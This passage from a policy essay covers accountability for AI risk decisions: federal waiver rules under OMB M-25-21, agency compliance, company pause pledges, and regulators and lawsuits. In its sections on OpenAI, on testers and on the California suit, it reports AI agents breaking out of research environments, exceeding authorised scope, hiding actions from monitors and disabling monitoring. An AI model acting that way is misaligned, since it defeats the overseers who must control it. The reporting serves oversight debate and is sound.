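| Waive or accept | Nothing changes | Nothing | 400 older applicants a month, who wait six weeks longer |

Restricting the model looks best, but it costs $750,000 over ten months, and the agency has to find that money too. An interim safeguard can be as unfunded as the repair. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the Agriculture Department, which has lost staff, calls human oversight of AI there untenable. An agency should check that it has enough staff before promising that people will review a model's output.

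Whichever option the agency picks, it needs to record a decision that someone can later hold it to. In the example, the deputy head of the agency could sign a one-page note on 8 December stating that the model will not screen anyone over seventy, because tests showed that it wrongly flags them, and that staff will check those claims by hand. A supervisor would re-examine fifty of these claims each month. Permission to run the model at all would lapse on 31 March unless the deputy head signed again after reading the supervisor's figures. The agency would publish a summary.

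The deputy head is senior enough to answer to Congress if the arrangement goes wrong. The reasons let a successor judge whether they still hold, and the published summary lets applicants' lawyers and the inspector general compare the promise with what happened. The expiry date matters most in practice because it switches the model off even if everybody has forgotten about it.

### Who should sign

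The auditor or safety researcher who found the problem shouldn't sign, because they would later have to judge their own decision. Auditors shouldn't hold repair budgets for the same reason. Finders also don't run the programme, so they can't remedy any harm. And if managers know that a finder can sign, they will press the finder to do so.

Avoiding a signatory who gains from waiting is harder. If the claims executive accepts the risk, the programme saves $75,000 a month in staff time and can put off a $1.2 million contract. OMB's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, makes this conflict likely because it tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk. It also encourages agencies to choose officials accountable for what the AI system is meant to achieve. These officials know the programme and will have to explain a failure, but they also have other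 uses for the money.

M-25-21 offers a partial safeguard by requiring someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system to review its impact assessment. The agency must show any comments to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can still sign. A stronger arrangement would let the claims executive stop or restrict the model without anyone else's approval, but require someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the delay to co-sign any waiver or risk acceptance. The record should also state how much the delay saves (e.g. "$1.2 million deferred") so that readers can judge how sceptically to read the reasons for it.

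### What M-25-21 requires

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing immigration risk and screening job applicants. The list also includes detecting fraud in government services, so the presumption covers the benefits agency's model.

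An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the Chief AI Officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer can overturn that judgement at any time, and has to send it to OMB only if OMB asks.

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI: test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it for harm, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, give people affected by its decisions access to human review and appeal, and let users and the public comment. They had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

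The duty to monitor includes a duty to apply appropriate mitigations. The benefits agency would probably comply if it excluded older applicants from the model and had staff check their claims. If it kept using the model unchanged, it would need a waiver.

Only the Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver, after consulting other officials, and may not delegate this power. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system and conclude in writing that compliance would make people less safe or their rights less secure overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. The agency reports the waiver and the evidence for it to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary as far as the law allows. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly.

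A lack of money is not a permitted ground for a waiver, though an agency can present the effects of a shortage as one. The benefits agency could not get a waiver by saying it lacks the $75,000 a month for manual checks, but it could say that checking those claims by hand with its present staff would halt payments to everyone. That might be true, and the Chief AI Officer would have to find out whether the agency had looked for staff to do the checks.

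The waiver rules require a senior official's signature, reasons and a public record, but not interim safeguards. Annual certification is also weaker than an expiry date, because M-25-21 does not say that an uncertified waiver lapses or limit how often an officer may certify it. Some agencies have added their own conditions. According to Langevin, requests at the General Services Administration go to a board of senior leaders as well as to the Chief AI Officer. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

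Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. Agencies must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The exemption makes sense for a pilot with a few hundred volunteers, but it gives an agency a reason to describe a system in regular use as a pilot.

### How agencies met the April deadline

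The previous rules, from 2024, required agencies that could not meet the 1 December 2024 deadline to request an extension by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. M-25-21 has no extension procedure. An agency with an unfinished system in April 2026 could waive a requirement or stop using the system.

Few agencies clearly did either. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs came closest to what OMB intended. It filled in nine fields about safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell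 short, though its inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Other agencies finished only part of the work. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department had no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

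A third option was to reclassify the system. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that its AI records system was no longer high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Copilot decision may well have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system costs nothing and removes every safeguard the rule would have required.

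Few agencies had waivers in use, according to FedScoop. One was the Energy Department, whose Chief AI Officer had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it's not obvious why it needed a waiver.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update by then. The gap was serious at Justice, where the FBI had nine deployed high-impact uses in January and had not completed any of the required practices for them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI may have done the work or switched the systems off since then, but Justice had still not updated its inventory when that article appeared.

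The share of AI uses that agencies call high-impact also varies more than their work would suggest. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports shares for 2025 of 59 percent at Veterans Affairs, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at Homeland Security. Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses. A system that helps the department handle data on the parents and guardians of children separated from their families no longer has the stricter label it had the year before. The figures alone don't prove that the department misclassified anything, but it did not answer questions about its reasoning.

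What counts as high-impact AI is still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's list presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. An agency can reconcile the two if a person really makes the decision and the AI output is only one input, but that is hard to establish from an inventory.

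The public record therefore does not show how many systems agencies stopped because of the deadline. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a government total of about 3,600 uses, of which agencies had retired roughly 9 percent, but those figures come from the inventory for the year before the deadline and include retirements for any reason. The inventories also do not show whether a shortage of money caused any of the delays.

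### Homeland Security's revisions

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, about three months late. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the new entries with those from January. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired two high-impact tools. One, which ICE had used since 2019, scored noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to evade detection. The other screened job applicants' résumés.

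Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called this deletion perhaps the most troubling entry. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to the "pilot" stage, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also removed the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

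Some changes raised a tool's classification. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, moved a screening tool up to high-impact and described its safeguards. When the Department of Homeland Security downgraded a visa database, it explained that the tool works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for decisions. Outsiders can test whether that explanation is right. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judge the whole record more harshly in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, arguing that the department and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards.

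In September 2026, a Homeland Security directive let the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Bowman objects that the officer can grant waivers without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, accepts that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy but still calls the provision a loophole.

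OMB's rules on reporting and yearly certification are government-wide policy, so they should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven minimum practices. They would not apply when the officer lifts a ban that exists only in the department's own directive, such as one that goes further than the law. For those bans, Bowman's description seems right.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some restarted under new controls, and others stayed paused until further changes were made.

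On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them in tests and extended monitoring. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, and restarted it on 28 August.

The company's two reasons were the breach and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a Critical model's risks during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. This requirement is closer than most company rules to a duty to fix a problem or stop.

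The standard for restarting depended on the work. Astra workloads could resume when they met the strictest security requirements, such as isolating model-written code and keeping risky workloads off the internet, which an engineer can check. The largest run had to wait for smaller runs to test the safeguards and provide "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended. The August announcement sets no score for that evidence, so an outsider could not have told on 28 August whether it was sufficient or the company had just waited long enough.

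The announcement also does not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. Under the framework, the decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which also loses revenue while training is paused. It therefore has a financial interest in restarting, much as the claims executive has one in waiting. A public statement signed by a named executive, with the view of the board's Safety and Security Committee attached, would have made the decision easier to assess.

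Monitoring, a condition of the restart, also has limits. OpenAI's system examines, among other things, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune notes that Anthropic and others have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously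 unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

This was a better exit test than a fixed number of weeks because it could have failed. But OpenAI itself ran the test, judged the result and made the repairs. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

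OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a sensible reason to withhold a model, but to know when it no longer applies, OpenAI would have to decide how often a model may exceed its scope, and in which tests.

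### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic once made the plainest commitment of this kind when it pledged, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and presented the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

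The argument for such a condition is serious. If one developer stops while equally capable rivals continue, the public may face much the same danger and lose a careful company's influence over how the technology develops. The objection is that the condition fails in a close race, when a commitment would matter most. No company then has a significant lead, so none has to pause, and each can point to the others. Each company also has to judge its own lead and has an obvious interest in the answer.

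OpenAI has a milder version of the same idea. In the April 2025 text that AiNews quotes, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check rigorously first. Both provisions allow something like a waiver on the ground that a competitor is already taking the risk.

The events of August do not fit neatly with either the hopeful or the gloomy account. OpenAI paused even though a rival might have continued. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, but by 31 August Anthropic was describing a pause of several weeks in some of its own higher-risk training. So a company without a firm pledge may still stop after something has gone wrong. These events do not show whether either company would stop because of a finding alone, before any incident, which is when a pledge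 is most useful.

### Does "fix it or stop" produce the money?

Supporters of a strict rule say that it gets repairs funded by making delay expensive. In the benefits example, stopping the model costs $300,000 a month in staff time, so after four months the agency has spent as much as the $1.2 million rebuild would cost. A budget office that sees those figures in December has a good reason to find the money by January. Restricting the model is kinder to applicants, but it costs only $75,000 a month and takes sixteen months to reach the same total, so it puts far less pressure on the budget office.

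The argument assumes that whoever controls the money bears the cost of stopping, but in a government agency that often isn't true. If the budget office refuses to pay for manual checks, claims pile up and applicants wait, while the office spends nothing extra. To create real pressure, the agency would have to commit staff to manual checks when it stops the model and charge the cost to whoever can fund the repair.

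An AI developer fits the theory better, because the executives who lose training time usually also control the engineers. In August OpenAI kept workloads stopped until they met its new requirements, as Business Today reported, and put substantial engineering work into making them comply. This is decent evidence that stopping work can move resources to a repair quickly. But OpenAI imposed the rule on itself after a public breach, when its executives would probably have assigned engineers to the repair anyway.

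The federal deadline is a larger-scale test, with mixed results. Veterans Affairs documented safeguards for 90 systems, and the threat of a shutdown plausibly helped. Some other agencies relabelled systems or let the deadline pass. No agency has reported how much money the rule freed up. A stop rule pressures people to act, and some will reclassify a system if that is cheaper than repairing it.

One argument against a strict rule is that stopping a system can hurt the people it serves. If Veterans Affairs had switched off its colonoscopy and breast exam tools because an appeals procedure was missing, doctors might have overlooked some cancers. Under M-25-21, a Chief AI Officer may waive a practice that would increase risks to safety overall. The argument is weakest when the unfixed system harms the same people it is supposed to help. It should also rest on a comparison with what staff would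 do without the system, which few agencies publish. The choice is rarely all or nothing, as the benefits agency's split between older and younger applicants shows.

A benefits agency has no rivals, so the objection that competitors will continue does not apply to it. For a frontier developer, the objection gets stronger as the stoppage gets longer. If a company makes a major release about every 110 days, a two-week pause takes up about 13 percent of one release cycle, which is painful but survivable. A six-month pause would take up more than a whole cycle, and few executives would order one unless their competitors paused too. A developer can therefore credibly commit to short stoppages for problems that engineers know how to fix. When nobody knows how to fix a problem, one company's commitment to stop is hard to believe, and the case for a rule that binds all developers is stronger.

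Strict rules may also discourage people from reporting. A tester who knows that a finding will shut down a colleague's project might soften it, record it as a curiosity or not run the test. The record of these cases doesn't measure how often this happens. The deleted entries at Homeland Security suggest that an office might do something similar, though the department has not explained the deletions and may have had innocent reasons.

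An organisation can reduce the problem by not requiring an immediate shutdown when a team reports a fault in its own system. For example, it could give that team 30 days to restrict the system and obtain funding before any shutdown, but give no grace period if an auditor discovers the fault. The grace period should not apply when the system could cause serious harm within those 30 days. An agent that can escape onto the internet, for instance, has to stop on the first day, whoever reports the fault.

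A workable rule would be "fix it, restrict it or stop it", with a deadline for the restriction and a named person who pays for it. This would create less pressure than an outright ban, but managers would be more likely to obey the decisions.

### How temporary decisions become permanent

The most common failure is probably that nobody decides. Between April and July 2026, Homeland Security had high-impact systems for which it had published no information on safeguards, no waivers and no statement that it had stopped them. If those systems were running, somebody was accepting the risk without signing anything. Similarly, no account of the unexplained behaviour that an OpenAI team noticed in May describes anyone weighing the danger and choosing to continue.

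If no authorised person has signed a decision within, say, ten working days of a serious finding, the system should by default go into a restricted mode that its engineers prepared before launch. Managers who dislike the restriction then have to sign a different decision.

Waivers fail more slowly, as renewal becomes routine. An official examines the evidence in the first year, but in the second a junior employee changes the date on the old form and the official signs it in a batch without reviewing the evidence again. There is no evidence yet on whether this will happen under M-25-21, because the rule is new and agencies have made little use of waivers. The warning sign will be a certification that repeats the previous year's reasons word for word. Each renewal should have to include new information, such as the latest error rate, the money the owner has requested since the last signature,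 and the response to that request. After two renewals, a more senior person should make the decision.

Interim safeguards become permanent because they work well enough to make the repair seem less urgent. Suppose the benefits agency restricts its model in December and the manual checks go smoothly. By October the call centre has taken its money back, the contractor has moved on, and staff routinely check 5,000 claims a month by hand. A permanent restriction can be a legitimate fix, and it might be the right one here. But then the agency should say so, put the $900,000 a year in its regular budget and stop reporting that a repair is on its way. Otherwise the next round of staff cuts will remove the people who do the checking, and the unrepaired model will still be available to do their work.

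## Forcing action when a fix has stalled

Suppose the benefits agency's budget office refuses to take $1.2 million from the call centre, and the agency head backs the refusal. The claims executive still owns the finding but has nobody left to ask inside the agency. A safety manager at an AI developer is in the same position when the chief executive decides that a launch matters more than a repair. In both cases, the fix then depends on someone outside the organisation.

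Outside bodies differ greatly in what they can do. The table shows for each one whether the recipient must answer a finding, whether it must fix the problem, and who pays.

| Outside body or arrangement | Must the recipient answer? | Must it fix the problem? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, auditing a federal agency | Yes, within 180 days | No | The agency, from its own budget |
| Congress, legislating for an agency | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | Congress, if it appropriates money; otherwise the agency |
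| The US and UK testing institutes | No | No | Taxpayers for the tests; the developer for any fix |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, or face a fine | Yes, if the Commission requests measures | The developer, for the fix |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | The companies, for whatever they choose to do |
| A court, in a case like California's against OpenAI | The company must respond to the suit | Only if the state wins or the company settles | Taxpayers for the state's case; the company for its defence and any changes |
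| The regulator proposed by a UK parliamentary committee | Yes | Yes; it could also pause training or block a release | Not settled |

For a federal agency, only Congress can both order a repair and provide new money for it. It could appropriate $1.2 million for the claims model and set a date for the rebuild. If it sets the date without providing the money, the claims executive still can't pay for the rebuild. A court could forbid the agency to use the model on older applicants, but it can't fund a replacement. Developers are easier to compel, since an outside body only has to make them change their priorities.

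### Testers that cannot compel

The US government's main tester of frontier models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. Both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and neither can order a company to fix anything.

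The British institute, AISI, has far more money than the US centre. According to the Associated Press, the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put the ratio at almost six to one, counting about $15 million for the US centre this year, including half of its $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. Transformer says AISI has over three times as many staff as the US centre.

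The gap is likely to grow. In October the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The extra £120 million should let AISI test more models more thoroughly, but it gives the institute no new power over the companies that make them.

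AISI also seems to have more influence than the US centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs about AISI's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A tester with access to the prime minister can get a company's attention without legal power, but it may lose that access when the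 prime minister changes.

The US centre has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In November the head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in.

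The US government has power over developers even though the centre is weak. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that Fall's office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that officials briefed him on its technical capabilities. But Fall and his staff, who were responsible for testing, seem to have had little influence on the result, which came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

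The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. An unintroduced draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre. More money would pay for more tests, and a statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore its findings unless Congress also required them to respond.

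### What a tester loses when it cannot publish

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

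The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that President Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement, so the two officials remain the only source for it.

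Publication matters to a tester without legal powers. Suppose the centre tests a new model in May and finds that the model disables the program monitoring it in eight of 100 trials. The developer promises a fix in its next major release, 110 days later. If the centre can publish the finding, business customers can keep the model away from sensitive systems in the meantime, and rival developers can check their own models for the same fault. When the next model comes out, anyone can ask whether the failure rate has risen or fallen.

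The developer may still fix the fault if the centre can't publish. OpenAI took one business day to repair security holes that the centre found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but that fix was cheap and the company had strong reasons to make it. When a fix would delay a launch, the developer can release the next model with the same fault, and customers won't know about the warning.

The centre also loses a way to show its worth, because a legislator deciding whether to give it $10 million or $100 million can't read its reports. Outside researchers can't correct its mistakes either. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody outside government could detect this, because there would be no published original to compare with the official account.

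Some secrecy is sensible, since a full report on how a model helps someone make a pathogen could be dangerous. The centre could instead publish each finding's date and severity, and whether the developer has fixed it, without describing the method.

Reporting to the White House might also give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, some people told the Associated Press. An official with the power to block a model could act on a private warning faster than public pressure would work. These advantages are hard to count on after the Mythos and Fable decisions, in which officials already had access to the centre's expertise and apparently gave it little weight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided by the executive in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

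### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include every frontier model sold in the EU.

The Commission usually starts by gathering information. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a risk. Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand documents and information from the developer by a set date. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code.

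Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. If the developer does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to fines for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

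For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. Monitoring a fleet of models for three months cost $30 million in the earlier example, so a developer facing the full fine would save a lot of money by paying for the monitor. The fine does not pay for any repair, but it lets a safety manager who could previously offer only a rough probability of harm show executives how much the company might have to pay.

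Before requesting measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers specific commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. This may be the most useful power when a fix has stalled, because the engineers who know the system can propose the repair and the company then has a legal duty to finish it. A good commitment would name the fault, the test for whether the repair worked, and the deadline.

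The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to move from a complaint to a request, and a developer could replace a model before an investigation ends. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use them.

### State laws and the audit gap

American states have moved faster than Congress. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in a company's framework can therefore become a legal obligation, and a finding that the company broke it can lead to a penalty.

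The penalty is small for a frontier developer. It would pay for about three days of the monitoring in the earlier example. Several violations could cost more, and the publicity might hurt more than the penalty. But a company that compared only the penalty with the cost of monitoring would leave the monitor off.

In 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI systems. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect quickly.

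Both should make it easier to tell a competent assessor from a consultant who is merely good at marketing, but a registered auditor can still write a finding that nobody acts on. A legislature that wants repairs has to add duties for the developer, for example by setting a deadline for answering each finding and letting an official penalise bad answers.

Annual audits, which Illinois's SB 315 provides for, have the same potential gap. Each year's auditor can check whether the previous audit's findings are still open, which puts some pressure on the developer even without an order to repair anything. But a developer can make three major releases in a year, so a fault reported in one audit could appear in three new models before the next.

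According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to hire a verification organisation to audit them, but would not require them to carry out its recommendations. The US centre would license and oversee these organisations.

Auditors can be wrong, and a company forced to follow every recommendation might weaken a good safeguard to satisfy a bad report. Congress could let developers refuse a recommendation if they give their reasons in writing, and let a public official overrule the refusal when the risk is serious. Federal agencies already have a similar process for managers who disagree with an auditor, although an official inside the agency settles the dispute.

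### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

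The combination of auditor and board committee is sound in principle. Executives responsible for a fault can quietly ignore an auditor who reports only to them, whereas board members can ask why no engineers are working on a fix and can replace the chief executive if they dislike the answer. But the board also wants the company to grow, and the company can end the auditor's contract. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies do what they agreed to do, according to the Associated Press.

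The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If a company publicly promises outside audits and then ignores the results, a state attorney general could quote that promise in a complaint about misleading statements. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument, but California is already making a similar one against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach of Hugging Face in July. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

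Bonta also claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security are deceptive. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it unlawfully endangers the public. He also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky.

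OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the breach, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

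A lawsuit is slower than a regulator's order. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued two months later, and his office complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. By the time he sued, OpenAI had rebuilt many of its research environments. A trial and appeals could take years, and the company may replace every model involved in the breach before they end. California's local governments began a public nuisance case against lead paint makers in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019.

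That case does show how a nuisance claim can pay for remediation, since the settlement money was for dealing with lead hazards in homes. Bonta's demand that OpenAI surrender profits, by contrast, would take away the gains from cutting corners without ensuring that the company fixes a faulty monitor. An order to change specific practices would do more for safety, provided a judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it. An order to "operate safely" would be nearly impossible to enforce, but an order to monitor every test in which a model can execute code would be much easier, since an expert could inspect the logs.

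A suit like this also affects what employees write down. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that detailed written findings are dangerous to keep and advise staff to discuss faults by phone. But an executive who has a written finding and fears a serious lawsuit has a strong reason to fund the fix. Legislators could encourage the better response by reducing penalties for companies that report a fault promptly and repair it.

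### What Californian and British advisers proposed

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. Its members included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers who proposed comprehension audits. The group wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy models. Companies would need verified plans for containing or shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

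An emergency power suits an agent that has escaped onto the internet, but it is too drastic for an ordinary stalled repair, such as fixing a monitoring tool that misses one type of attack. The baseline standards would matter more for that kind of repair, because an assessor could report the missing protection as a breach of a rule rather than as a matter of opinion. Newsom's announcement did not name a funding source for the new supervision or any repairs it might require.

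On the same day, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a longer set of proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt a deployment. It praises AISI's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

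A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the powers of the regulator the bill would create. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. A material change in a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. These powers suit stalled fixes better than the power to order an emergency shutdown alone, because the regulator could start by demanding evidence and go further only if the developer resisted.

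The new regulator would be separate from AISI. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint would instead give AISI more authority, because she thinks a government assessor offers a clearer route from testing to enforcement. A single body could act faster on its own findings. But developers now show AISI unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show it less if it could punish them for what it found. A separate regulator could leave this arrangement in place, as long as AISI had to pass on serious findings. The case for separation would be weaker if the law required developers to provide access to their models.

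None of the committee's ten gaps concerns the regulator's budget or the cost of repairs. Developers would presumably pay for their own fixes, which is reasonable for companies that can afford to build frontier models. How to fund the regulator is a harder question, because it would need staff who could earn far more at the companies they supervised.

### Who should pay the auditors

In 2024 the Commons science committee judged that the £10 million the government had given regulators for AI work was not enough. According to Tech Monitor, the committee asked the next government to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace public money.

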